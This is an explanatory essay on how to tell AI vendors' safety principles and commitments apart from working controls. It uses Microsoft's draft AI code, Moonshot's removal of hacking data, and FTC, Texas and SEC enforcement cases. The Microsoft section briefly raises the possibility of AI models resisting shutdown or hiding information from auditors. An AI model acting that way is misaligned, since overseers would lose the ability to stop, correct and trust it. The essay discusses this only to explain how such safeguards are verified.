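# Telling stated AI safety principles from working safeguards in vendor claims

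## What a safety claim can assert: principles, commitments and controls

AI vendors, the companies that build AI models or sell products based on them, make public safety claims on product pages and in codes of conduct, policy documents and new model announcements. Customers rely on these claims when they choose a supplier, and regulators and courts consult them when something has gone wrong. In a safety claim, a vendor may describe what it values, promise to do something later, or report that a protection already exists and works. Someone who mistakes a stated value for a working protection may be unprotected without knowing it.

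Principles, commitments and controls are easy to confuse because they can be worded the same way. "Our models must accept shutdown" could express a hope, a plan for next year's training, or a measured result. To tell which is meant, it helps to ask what observation would show the statement to be false.

### What would show each kind of statement false

A principle is a statement of what a company values or aims at. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models with the guiding idea that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). No single test can show this to be false. If Microsoft shipped a harmful product, it could answer that it still puts people first and had made a mistake. A long run of decisions that put people second would make the principle hard to believe, but that is a judgement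 about character, and fair-minded people could disagree about it.

A commitment is a promise to do a stated thing in future, and a company can keep it, break it or withdraw it. Microsoft (2023) promised that if it trained new and highly capable foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run), one or more independent experts from outside the company would red-team them before release, meaning they would deliberately try to make the models misbehave. Microsoft would break this promise if it released such a model without that outside testing, but the phrase "new and highly capable" lets Microsoft decide which models count. Microsoft also promised to share summarised results with "key stakeholders" in an appropriate manner, which is so vague that it would be hard to show the company had failed to do it. Promises with no date have a similar weakness, because the company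 could still keep them later. A broken promise was not necessarily false when the company made it, since the company may have meant to keep it.

A control is a specific technical or organisational measure in place to prevent, detect or limit a stated harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malware and a rule that two named managers must sign off each model release. A claim about a control concerns the present or the past, so it can be false. For example, an inspector might find that the filter doesn't exist or has been switched off.

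Vendors often mix principles and controls in one sentence. Microsoft writes in its documentation for cloud customers that it embeds its responsible AI principles into development by following an internal standard, and that this standard "ensures" fairness, reliability, safety and several other qualities "by design". The standard may well contain controls, but this statement doesn't name any that a customer could look for.

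### Five questions about a control

Suppose a vendor sells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, and says that a person approves every payment the agent makes. That is a claim about a control, and it contains several smaller claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Question | In the payments example | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
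| Does it exist? | Does the software contain an approval step? | The code, the settings or a live demonstration |
| Is it well designed? | Does the approver see enough, and have long enough, to catch a bad payment? | A trial in which testers slip in bad payments |
| Does it operate? | Did a person approve each payment from January to June? | Payment records matched against approvals |
| Over what scope? | Does the step also apply when a customer's own program drives the agent? | A list of the products, interfaces, versions and dates covered |
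| Who checked? | Did anyone other than the vendor look? | The checker's name, paymaster and level of access |

Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its purpose if it ran as described. Operating effectiveness is whether it ran as described throughout a stated period. Neither implies the other. If an approver clicks "yes" four hundred times an hour, the payments control runs as described but catches nothing. A well-designed approval screen doesn't help in a month when an engineer has bypassed it to clear a backlog. Accountants who examine service providers already distinguish the two, and they test operation by sampling records from the period.

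Scope is the set of products, models, interfaces, sites and dates that a claim or an audit covers. A vendor can mislead without saying anything false by putting a true statement about one product on a page that customers of another product also read. The question of who checked concerns the evidence for a control rather than the control itself. A control may work well even if nobody outside the vendor has examined it, but outsiders then have less reason to think it does.

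The approval step in the example is ordinary software, and it is either there or not. Many AI safeguards instead change how a model tends to behave, through the data or rewards used in training. They make a behaviour less frequent, but rarely impossible. Their design effectiveness is therefore a matter of degree, and a vendor has to state which harm a safeguard addresses and how large its effect is.

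### Microsoft's draft code: detailed, and not yet in use

"People matter more than AI" comes from Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026. According to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026), the draft is 37 pages long and covers the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models.

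In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, Bas Hennis (2026) of the training firm Future Prep reviews the code's clauses from a buyer's point of view. He reports that the models must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, and must not hide information from human auditors. An agent that works on its own has an agreed stopping condition, after which it may not continue or restart until someone reauthorises it. If a model could succeed at a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task.

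These read like descriptions of controls, and an engineer could test most of them, for example by giving the model a long task, ordering it to stop halfway, and seeing what it does. But Microsoft states in the preface that it is not using the document to train its models today. It plans a revised version toward the end of the year to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. In the conclusion, it calls the code a north star and not a guarantee of present performance.

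For now the shutdown clause is a principle, though an unusually detailed one. If a tester ordered a current MAI model to stop and it carried on, the result would matter to the model's users but would not contradict the draft, because Microsoft claims nothing there about how current models behave. The plan to develop models under the revised code is a commitment, which Microsoft would break by developing its 2027 models without the code. The tester's experiment could disprove a claim about a control only after Microsoft trains a model on the code and then states that this model accepts shutdown.

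The draft is not evidence that current MAI models either accept or resist shutdown. They may accept it for other reasons, and an operator can usually stop a model by ending the computer process that runs it, even if the model is inclined to resist.

The code's scope is also narrower than a customer might assume. Microsoft states in the glossary that the code does not extend to other models merely because Microsoft uses or hosts them. The code covers one MAI model built into GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, but not the product around it. A Copilot customer who cares about the shutdown clause would have to ask which model each feature uses. Hennis advises buyers to treat the code "as evidence, not as a control", which seems right provided they remember that it is evidence of Microsoft's stated position.

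### Moonshot's data removal: in use, with a modest effect

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro in an announcement that contained a principle, a commitment and a claim about a control. The principle was that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in the wording of ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it.) The commitment, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, was to publish the full weights by 4 November. Moonshot did so on that date, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

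The control was to remove security-related training data. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to two sources: security-related text in the general training data, and security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

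Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test. The model has three attempts to run code of its choosing by exploiting a recently disclosed flaw in real software such as the Linux kernel. It receives the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint. A version that had kept the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores of 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival Chinese lab DeepSeek.

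Whether that is good design depends on the purpose. If the aim was to keep a capable hacking tool out of the wrong hands, the removal achieved little. The score rose 48 points over Kimi K3 and would have risen 57 without the removal, so the removal cut the increase by about a sixth. The control looks better against Moonshot's stated, relative aim of not pushing the frontier outward. By Moonshot's own figures, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above the DeepSeek model to below it. Moonshot also states that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

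The scores may also be less reliable than their decimal places suggest. All four are multiples of 1/21 (19/21, 18/21, 17/21 and 7/21), as a test of 21 tasks would produce, though a test of 42 or more could produce them too. If there were 21 tasks, the model completed only two fewer after the removal, a gap that chance alone could easily explain.

Moonshot had to apply this control only once, by removing the data before training, whereas a filter has to run every day. The effect lasts until somebody trains the model further. Anyone who downloads the weights can train security material back in, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies, so the control covers only the model as released, not what others make from it.

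Moonshot produced all of these figures itself, but because the weights are public, outsiders can now run the model through hacking tests and see whether it is roughly as strong as Moonshot reported. Reproducing the 81% exactly would also require Moonshot's own tasks. British and American government testing bodies have already done a similar check on the previous model, published in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which also asks a model to turn a known flaw into a working attack. That is close to Moonshot's 33.3%, but the tasks differ, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

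Outsiders cannot check whether removing the data lowered the score. They would need the version that kept the data, and they would need to know that the two versions differed in nothing else. Moonshot has good reason not to publish the version that kept the data, since doing so would release the skill it meant to hold back. The with-and-without comparison is still more than most vendors offer, and Maier is right to call it rare, but Moonshot is the public's only source for the 90.5%.

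### Safety-washing and its neighbours

Safety-washing is presenting an organisation or product as safer than its conduct warrants. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for environmental reasons while saving money on laundry. Around 2022 and 2023, people discussing AI risk on internet forums applied the idea to AI companies. They reasoned that public worry about AI was growing, that real safety work was expensive, and that a company could get much of the credit just by appearing careful. Few of their examples involved outright lies. A company might adopt whichever theory of safety suited its existing products, or it might found a safety team and publicise it to journalists but give it little power.

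Early replies objected that an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but researchers do not agree on what makes an AI company safe, so people could accuse anyone whose research priorities differ from their own of "safety-washing". A team that works on making chatbots less sexist may sincerely regard that as safety work, and may be right. This is a serious problem for verdicts on whole companies, but much less of one for narrow claims, such as that a filter ran in March, because their truth does not depend on a theory of AI risk.

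AI washing differs from safety-washing. It means making false or exaggerated claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. Selling a simple script as "AI-powered" is AI washing. Advertising human oversight that nobody carries out is safety-washing, even if the AI system is real. The two overlap when a product is meant to protect people. For example, exaggerating a scanner's ability to recognise weapons also exaggerates how safe it keeps people.

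Honest aspiration and safety-washing can use the same words. Microsoft's draft is a fair example of honest aspiration because the company stated the limits in the document itself. A salesperson who quoted the shutdown clause without the preface and told a customer that Microsoft's models never resist being switched off would be safety-washing, even if the salesperson believed it.

Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word in a separate, more technical sense. They compared models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests meant to measure safety, with their scores on tests of general capability. Many of the safety scores mostly tracked general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety while reporting every number truthfully. The finding also bears on claims about controls, because a vendor's safety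 score may have risen for reasons unrelated to the advertised safeguard.

### Why publish principles at all

Even if a principle protects nobody by itself, a company has a reason to write one, because somebody has to decide what the controls are for. Moonshot's 81% would be hard to interpret without the stated aim about the frontier, which lets readers at least argue over whether the company met its own standard. Publishing the principle also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Hennis suggests that a buyer keep Microsoft's code on file and compare the models' observed behaviour with it, and Maier points out that people could now ask other developers for the kind of comparison that Moonshot published.

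But principles can take the place of action. They take little effort to write, and if customers reward a well-written code as much as a tested safeguard, the company has less reason to pay for the safeguard. The forum writers feared this when they borrowed the story of the hotel towels. Microsoft can already point to its 37 pages, though it is not yet training any model on them.

Which of these effects is stronger probably depends on how specific the principle is. A tester can turn Microsoft's stopping condition into an experiment, but not "people matter more than AI". Being specific is also riskier for the company. American courts treat sufficiently general praise or aspiration as puffery rather than a statement of fact, so a vague principle earns goodwill at little legal risk, while a precise one gives critics and plaintiffs a claim they can use against the company. Accepting that risk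 counts in favour of Microsoft's draft, even before it controls anything.

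## Performance claims that lacked evidence: Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces

Regulators can check a vendor's claim if it is precise, and in the United States the one most likely to do so is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Between November 2024 and August 2025 the FTC settled with three companies over what they had told customers about AI products: Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools; IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software; and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. In September 2024 Texas reached a similar settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. No company admitted wrongdoing and none of the disputes went to trial, so the regulators' accounts remain allegations.

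### The legal test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if something it says, does or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person in their position, and if the point is material, meaning it would probably affect what they buy or do (FTC, 2016). If a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive.

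Substantiation is the evidence a company must hold before it makes an objective claim. The FTC requires a "reasonable basis" for such claims, a rule that dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review comment on the case, the FTC warned that an unsupported claim would break the law even if the product worked as advertised.

The amount of evidence a claim needs depends on several factors, which the law firm Davis+Gilbert lists as the type of claim and product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the ease of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field would consider reasonable. On these factors, a claim that a scanner keeps guns out of a school needs much stronger support than a claim that an app saves time. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation also requires advertisers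 who imply they have a particular kind of proof to have that proof. An advertiser that quotes a figure such as "98.3%" implies that somebody measured it. British advertising rules similarly require an advertiser to hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before publishing it.

The substantiation rule saves the FTC a lot of work. To prove that a scanner misses weapons, the FTC would have to test scanners, but it can show that a claim lacks support by asking for the company's evidence and reading it. Readers may therefore learn little from an FTC order about how well the product works.

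### Workado: a test on the wrong kind of text

From November 2022 to June 2024 Workado, formerly Content at Scale, advertised an "AI Content Detector" on its website. Customers pasted in text, and the tool coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how machine-written it seemed. Light use was free, and for about a year Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month. The FTC's *Complaint* quotes advertisements claiming "98.3% accuracy" in telling human text from the output of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other systems. Workado also told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

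Workado's detector used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and used nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results. Their best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and ran no tests of its own.

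Workado's claim is an easy case under the FTC's test. The company sold mainly to marketers, advertisers and students, and a reasonable marketer would assume that the advertised accuracy applied to marketing copy. The claim was material because accuracy is the main reason to choose one detector over another. The evidence was genuine but covered a different kind of text, so Workado's error was one of scope, in the previous section's terms.

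The FTC made a smaller mistake of its own. Its press release contrasted the advertised 98% with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" and compared the detector to a coin toss. But in the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that the model recognised as AI-written. Accuracy also counts how often the model is right about human texts. If the 53.2% and the 74.5% came from the same test, and half of the texts in it were human, the model must have been right about 95.8% of the human ones, because 74.5 is midway between 53.2 and 95.8. It would then have mislabelled about one in 24 human texts as AI-written, compared with half for a coin toss.

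A teacher who fears accusing an innocent student would care about that difference, but a marketer checking whether a search engine will spot AI-written copy would care more about the 53.2% and find the tool nearly useless. Neither figure is close to the claimed 98%, so the FTC's case still holds.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado may make claims about how well a detector works only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. That means tests or studies that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Workado must also keep the records behind the evidence. These include where the test data came from and how the company kept it separate from the training data. They also include why the data suits customers' expected use of the product, which would have exposed the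 original problem immediately.

The order runs for 20 years and requires Workado to email its customers that it has stopped making the accuracy claims. It includes no payment, but later violations could cost Workado up to $53,088 each. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025, after the privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote in support.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty for Workado to post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. This useful provision seems to have been dropped. The proposed order does not contain it, although one of the order's definitions still refers to it, and the FTC did not list it among the final terms. Workado must still hold the evidence, but the listed terms give customers no right to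 see it.

### Evolv: claims that could not all hold at once

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to assess the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. Evolv marketed it as better than a metal detector because visitors would not have to stop or empty their pockets. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 schools in 40 states had one.

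The FTC alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, someone reportedly brought a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed a student with it. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC also disputed the label "weapons detection". Its complaint, as quoted by Inside Global Tech, called this "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

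The sensitivity setting explains much of the Evolv case. According to the allegations summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and at higher settings false alarms removed much of its advantage over a metal detector. One setting might have caught more weapons and another might have kept the queue moving, but a school can use only one at a time. At a 50% false alarm rate, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 every morning, so it would still need the staff that Evolv had promised to save.

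Evolv also cited a field-test report on its scanner from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security at the University of Southern Mississippi, which it called "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describes a 25-page public version of the report and a 52-page version that was released only by mistake, in response to a public records request. In the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but missed two very small handguns, and it detected only 58% of knives.

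A federal court entered the settlement on 5 December 2024. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv must have competent and reliable evidence for claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results. Some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 also got 60 days to cancel. Schools that ran a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners or later deployed more did not qualify.

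Evolv disagreed with the allegations and argued that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing language, not the "core efficacy" of its products. This argument has some merit, since the FTC did not ban the scanner or allege that it never finds weapons, and Evolv can point to cases where the scanner found guns in schools. But the FTC did allege that the scanner had missed weapons in ordinary use, which concerns its performance as well as its marketing.

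When the cancellation period ended, Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers had kept their contracts. This is reasonable evidence that most were satisfied, but weak evidence about detection, because a school sees every false alarm and learns of a missed knife only if somebody finds or uses it. Schools that had already trained their staff and changed their morning routines may also have stayed for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

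The commissioners disagreed about the right to cancel. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite contracts under the part of the Act it used. In 2021 the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled that the FTC could not use that part to recover money for customers. Ferguson thought the right to cancel was lawful but at the "very edge" of the agency's authority. In cases like these, the FTC can usually make a company stop an unsupported claim but may struggle to compensate the people who believed it.

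### IntelliVision: which kind of bias?

IntelliVision's software lets people unlock a home security system or smart-home panel by scanning their face. The FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out what the company told buyers. Ferguson's statement on the case and the FTC's press release describe what was wrong with those claims.

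| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
| --- | --- |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | Not among the top 100 algorithms in US government tests |
| Trained on millions of faces | Trained on images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Error rates differed substantially by sex and race |
| Photos and videos cannot fool it | Too little evidence for so absolute a claim |

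The accuracy claim was the easiest to check, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes rankings of face recognition software. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that IntelliVision's latest software ranked outside the top 100 in tests that compare two images to see whether they show the same person. It also reports that an older version ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of tests that search for a face among many stored ones. The FTC's point that the software was outside the top 100 is therefore not true of every test, but 74th place is still far from "one of the highest".

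The bias claim was harder to assess. Face recognition can fail by rejecting the right person, which locks owners out of their homes, or by accepting the wrong one, which may let a stranger in. The FTC alleged that both error rates varied by sex and race. In his statement on the case, Ferguson (2024) noted that "bias" could mean unequal error rates, but could also refer to the developers' intentions or to how hard they tried to avoid disparities. He did not choose among these meanings. He argued that because IntelliVision used the word without defining it, the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates, which the software allegedly lacked.

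This rule limits a vendor's ability to defend a claim by arguing that a word in it is ambiguous. "We care about fairness" is probably puffery, but "zero bias" is a factual claim under any of Ferguson's definitions. A company that means only one of those definitions can specify it in the claim.

The FTC voted 5–0 to finalize the order in January 2025. IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The *Decision and Order* requires the company to have competent and reliable testing before it makes claims about accuracy, lack of bias or resistance to fake faces. The company must record how many people appear in the test images, any demographic and skin-tone information it collected, and any results that contradict its claims. The order sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups, so IntelliVision could comply by publishing mediocre results honestly or by making no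 such claims.

### Pieces: fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. Such software can hallucinate, meaning it writes something that is false or that the patient's record does not support. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000.

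The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that Pieces's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement, under the state's deceptive trade practices law, carried no fine. For five years, Pieces must either disclose what any such figure it advertises means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.

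The attorney general did not publish his own figure for the error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advertised rate was false. They can still work out how much evidence the advertised rate would need.

Suppose each summary independently has probability *p* of containing a severe hallucination. The chance that *n* summaries contain none is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe hallucinations, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that would give this result a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations.

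Reviewing 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and with two errors about 630,000. If they overlooked half of the severe errors, they would need to review 600,000 summaries and find none.

A smaller check can look impressive but prove little. If reviewers read 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe error rate would be about 1 in 3,300, thirty times the advertised rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times worse than advertised, a sample of that size would still contain no severe errors 37% of the time.

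This assumes everyone agrees on what "severe" means. The following invented figures show how much the definition can matter for the same 100,000 summaries.

| What counts as severe | Errors found | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any false statement about the patient | 300 | 1 in 333 |
| A false statement that could change treatment | 40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, if the clinician also failed to correct it | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
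| A false statement that actually harmed the patient | 0 | None found |

A vendor could consider advertising a rate below 1 in 100,000 only under the last definition, and even zero errors in 100,000 summaries would support a claim of only about 1 in 33,000. Counting only uncorrected errors also credits the software for mistakes that clinicians catch, and clinicians may check less carefully once they hear that severe errors almost never happen.

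The error rate also depends on the unit counted. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one per 5,000 summaries. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary could also kill somebody, even if the summary contains no hallucinations.

The choice of sample can change the result just as much. Suppose 90% of hospital stays are routine, with one severe error per million summaries, and the other 10% are complicated, with one per 5,000. The overall rate is then about 1 in 48,000, twice what the vendor advertised, but a vendor that tested only routine stays would measure a rate about one-twentieth as high. The summaries may also not be independent. If the software misreads one patient's record and repeats the mistake in ten daily summaries, those ten are closer to one observation than to ten, so 300,000 summaries of 30,000 patients may provide much less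 evidence than the formula assumes.

The Texas settlement deals with these problems fairly well. A hospital that knows the definition and the method can do this arithmetic itself and ask whether the vendor's patients resembled its own.

### Where enforcement stands

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review the previous administration's investigations and to seek changes to any past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The main result so far came in December 2025, when the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate product reviews (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The earlier FTC had argued that Rytr gave users the means to post fake reviews. The new leadership objected that nobody had accused Rytr of deceiving anyone itself, or of knowing that its users would.

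The Rytr decision concerned what customers might do with a tool, so it did not protect vendors that misdescribe their own products. The FTC approved the final Workado order a month after the Action Plan appeared. In May 2026 it announced settlements with three marketing companies over "Active Listening", a supposed AI service that would target advertisements using conversations picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the companies had no such tool and were reselling email lists. They agreed to pay a combined $930,000. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the agency's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024 and says that seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. These rules can therefore also benefit companies that buy AI products.

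Few of the recent cases concern safety, though. Apart from an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, discussed below, the FTC's 2026 work has mostly dealt with invented capabilities and promised earnings. The settlement with Air AI, for example, includes an $18 million judgment over claims about income, refunds and business growth.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems, and took comments until the end of the month. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains the theory that a company may deceive users if it secretly steers outputs toward some other goal, because users expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers. Ordinary hallucinations generally would not count as deception. But DiResta notes that a company could still break the law by misrepresenting how likely inaccurate outputs are,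 which is what Texas accused Pieces of doing.

The proposal could also affect safeguards. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that changes outputs to avoid liability under Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. A vendor that adjusts a model's answers for safety reasons might need to disclose this prominently to users, since the FTC does not accept a disclosure buried in the terms of service.

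### Do these orders burden innovation?

Rytr best illustrates the case against strict enforcement. In his dissent from the original order, Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, warned that punishing a general-purpose tool for its possible misuse "risks strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". A similar worry applies to performance claims. Good tests cost money, which a start-up may not have, and a 20-year order is long compared with the life of most AI products. A company that has to support every reasonable interpretation of its words may also struggle to know in advance how much testing is enough.

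Ferguson does not take the argument that far. He supported the Evolv and IntelliVision settlements, and in April 2026 he told the Senate that acting against deception encourages growth in the AI market, as Fleischaker (2026) reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. The reasoning is that false claims hurt honest competitors. A company that truthfully advertised a text detector as 85% accurate would have lost customers to Workado, which claimed 98%.

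How much evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. Workado could have advertised 98% accuracy "on research abstracts" without running any new tests, because the students had already done the work. A company like Pieces could tell hospitals that clinicians had read 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors, which would take a thirtieth of the reading that Pieces's actual claim required. The four settlements discourage companies from claiming more than their evidence supports, but none of them bans the product or sets a minimum standard of performance.

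The stronger objection is that companies may respond by saying less. Fleischaker advises them to distinguish aspirations from present-tense claims, which need evidence now. This is sensible legal advice, but companies could follow it by deleting the figures and keeping the aspirations. A hospital would learn much more by asking Pieces how it arrived at 1 in 100,000 than by asking a vendor what it means by "committed to accuracy".

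## When a security statement can be false: SEC v. SolarWinds

A company that deletes specific figures from its statements but keeps the aspirations is relying on the legal doctrine of puffery. A shopkeeper who calls his coffee the best in town has not lied, because no sensible customer takes him literally, and American judges are similarly tolerant of companies that praise their own ethics or diligence. The best example of the limits of this tolerance is a computer security case. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought it against the software company SolarWinds in October 2023.

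SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion product. As many as 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, had installed the updates. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Much of the case concerned a web page that SolarWinds had published about three years before anyone discovered the attack.

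### The web page and the internal emails

On this page, the Security Statement, SolarWinds told customers how it protected its own systems. It said it set access to sensitive data "on a need-to-know / least privilege necessary basis", meaning that employees could reach only what their jobs required. It also claimed to enforce complex passwords with both letters and numbers, and to follow a secure development lifecycle, in which programmers routinely check and test software for security as they write it.

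The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that all of this was misleading and that SolarWinds had left problems with access controls unsolved for years. The company allegedly gave many employees administrator rights they did not need, and Brown's own presentations described access to critical systems as inappropriate. In 2019 an outside researcher warned the company that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was visible on the public internet.

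The allegation about software development is the most useful for reading AI vendors' claims. According to the SEC, an internal email from January 2018 acknowledged that the company did not do some of the things described in that part of the Security Statement, and suggested telling anyone who asked that teams would start adopting the lifecycle during 2018. If the SEC was right, SolarWinds presented a commitment as a control already in place.

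The attack is poor evidence of whether the Security Statement was true. Skilled hackers sometimes get past good controls, and a company with bad controls can go years without a breach. The SEC argued that the statement would have been fraudulent even if nobody had attacked SolarWinds.

### The July 2024 ruling

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed all the claims except those about the Security Statement, as Prager and Sarlitto (2024) explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*.

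Engelmayer focused on access controls and passwords. He held that the SEC had adequately alleged that SolarWinds presented both as strong while its staff were telling one another otherwise. That was enough for the claim to proceed, so he did not have to decide whether the description of software development would have sufficed alone. The alleged failures were also widespread and long-lasting, which made them hard to excuse as lapses from a policy the company generally followed. Because SolarWinds sold software to organisations that cared intensely about security, he thought its own security would matter to investors. SolarWinds objected that it had written the page for customers, but investors could read it too.

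He treated the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases differently. In one, SolarWinds claimed to place a premium on the security of its products. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall*, he considered this material non-specific marketing, and so puffery. The two sets of statements allow an unusually close comparison for case law, because the same company made both, about the same subject and in roughly the same years, with the same alleged weaknesses behind them. The main difference was how much the wording committed the company to.

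Other claims failed for reasons unrelated to puffery. Engelmayer found that SolarWinds had warned investors plainly enough about the risk of a cyberattack, and that its first announcement of the attack was fair given how little the company knew at the time. He also rejected the SEC's attempt to apply a law on "internal accounting controls" to weak passwords, because that law concerns financial accounting.

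### What remains after the SEC dropped the case

In July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November they asked to end the case instead. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) attributes the agency's decision to "the exercise of its discretion". McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the filing does not explain what had changed since July. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

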